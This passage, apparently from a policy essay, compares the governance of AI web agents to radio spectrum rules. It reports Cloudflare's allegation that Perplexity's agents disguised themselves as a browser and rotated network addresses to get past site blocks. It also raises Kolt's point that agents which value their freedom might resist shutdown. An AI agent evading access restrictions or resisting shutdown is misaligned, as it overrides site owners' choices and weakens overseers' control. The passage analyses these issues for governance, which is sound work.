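The working group planned to finish its main specifications by April 2026, according to the protocol guide *web-bot-auth*, but IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) was still a draft in September. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, already checks the signatures. According to the guide, Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute but doesn't check the one-time numbers that would reveal a reused signature. Someone who intercepted a signed request might therefore be able to repeat it until the signature expired.

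As with spectrum permits, a missing signature doesn't identify the sender of a request. A site could block all unsigned traffic only if it had another way to admit people's browsers.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, told all automated visitors to stay out and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' contents when Cloudflare's staff asked. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked the declared crawlers, Perplexity used a program that posed as the Chrome browser on a Mac and kept changing its network addresses. It estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped when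 it met the same restrictions.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers. This is the closest any sanction on AI agents has come to spectrum jail, because it covered many sites at once.

Perplexity replied that the 3 to 6 million requests Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an agent that fetches a page because a user has just asked a question is not a crawler and should have the same access as the user's browser.

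Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity could obtain pages from sites that had tried to keep it out, but much weaker evidence of how often it did so. Cloudflare's estimate of the frequency depended on recognising a disguised program from its behaviour, and several customers using the same browser service could look alike. Perplexity's logs could have shown the true frequency, but no neutral party examined them.

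The second part of Perplexity's reply concerns the rule rather than the evidence. If a person is allowed to read a page, a single visit by their agent seems no more harmful to the server than their own visit. But an agent may open 50 pages to answer one question, and it doesn't look at the advertisements that pay for them.

American courts have given site owners mixed support. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed its robots.txt file. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't physically stop anyone. In March 2026, a federal judge in California provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, because the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. An appeals court then paused the order. The two rulings suggest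 that a site's position is stronger when it restricts access with a password as well as stating its rules.

### One gatekeeper or many

Cloudflare says that about a fifth of all websites use its network. It can therefore notice a program that sends a few requests to each of thousands of sites, too few for any one site's owner to find suspicious. It can also make a ban a harsher penalty, since the program's operator would lose access to all the sites that enforce it. Site owners who keep their own blocklists know better which visitors they want but have to detect each new disguise themselves.

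A central verifier's mistakes affect many sites at once. Suppose each of 1,000 sites wrongly blocks 1% of honest visitors, and the errors are independent. The average honest visitor is then blocked from ten sites. If all the sites instead rely on one company with the same error rate, 1% of honest visitors are blocked from every site. In early 2025, users of Pale Moon and other uncommon browsers complained that Cloudflare's checks were locking them out of sites in this way. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many legitimate visitors such checks turn away.

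A large network company also has its own interests. Cloudflare sells a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers, and one of its engineers wrote the draft on signed requests with a co-author from Google, which runs a large crawler. A network company could also shut down its service, as Google is doing with its 3.5 GHz database. An open standard for signatures reduces both problems because any site can check a signature without using Cloudflare. The IETF group's July 2026 agenda also included a proposal for anonymous authentication, which could matter to people whose agents would otherwise identify them (IETF, 2026).

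Sites could share reports of abuse but decide for themselves how to respond. A site might slow down a visitor after one report and block it only after several sites had independently detected the same behaviour. A blocked visitor would need a way to appeal to somebody other than the company that blocked it.

### Harm that nobody has defined

Radio regulators can state how much interference an incumbent must tolerate, but there is no equivalent limit for websites. An agent might overload a server, copy articles or find the cheapest flight without showing its user any advertisements, and site owners may call all three harmful. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with collusion, because whether cooperation is harmful or useful depends on context. They warn that harsh sanctions could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation too.

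The comparison with radio works for server load, because a site can measure load and publish a limit in requests per minute. The comparison works poorly for the other complaints. An agent that copies one article hardly reduces the capacity left for anyone else, so that dispute is a matter for copyright law. A travel site that loses advertising revenue may be like an incumbent that objects to competition rather than interference.

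### Fast, opaque agents

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI. Penalties work only if the agent cares about money or freedom. Developers could build agents that do, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Penalties also don't cure incompetence, which causes many failures. People can't watch agents that act faster than humans and make decisions humans can't interpret, and AI systems that watched the agents could fail in the same ways.

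These objections are strongest where judging an action requires understanding why the agent took it. Counting requests doesn't require that understanding, and a server can do it as fast as the requests arrive. Penalties on operators don't depend on what agents value, and they give operators a reason to replace incompetent agents.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that because agents are software, engineers should limit what the agents can do instead of threatening them. Many services already offer an API, an interface that lets other programs make only certain kinds of request. If a shop's API accepts at most ten orders a day from each account, an agent can't place a thousand by mistake.

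For services that agents reach through an API, this is better than punishment, because it prevents the harm and nobody has to find a culprit. But agents can often bypass the API. Kolt describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, used websites by typing, clicking and scrolling like a person. To keep such an agent to the API, a site would have to recognise it among human visitors, or make the API attractive enough that the agent's operator chose it. The site could offer faster answers or higher limits through the API, much as the FCC has proposed allowing extra power for indoor Wi-Fi controlled by a database.
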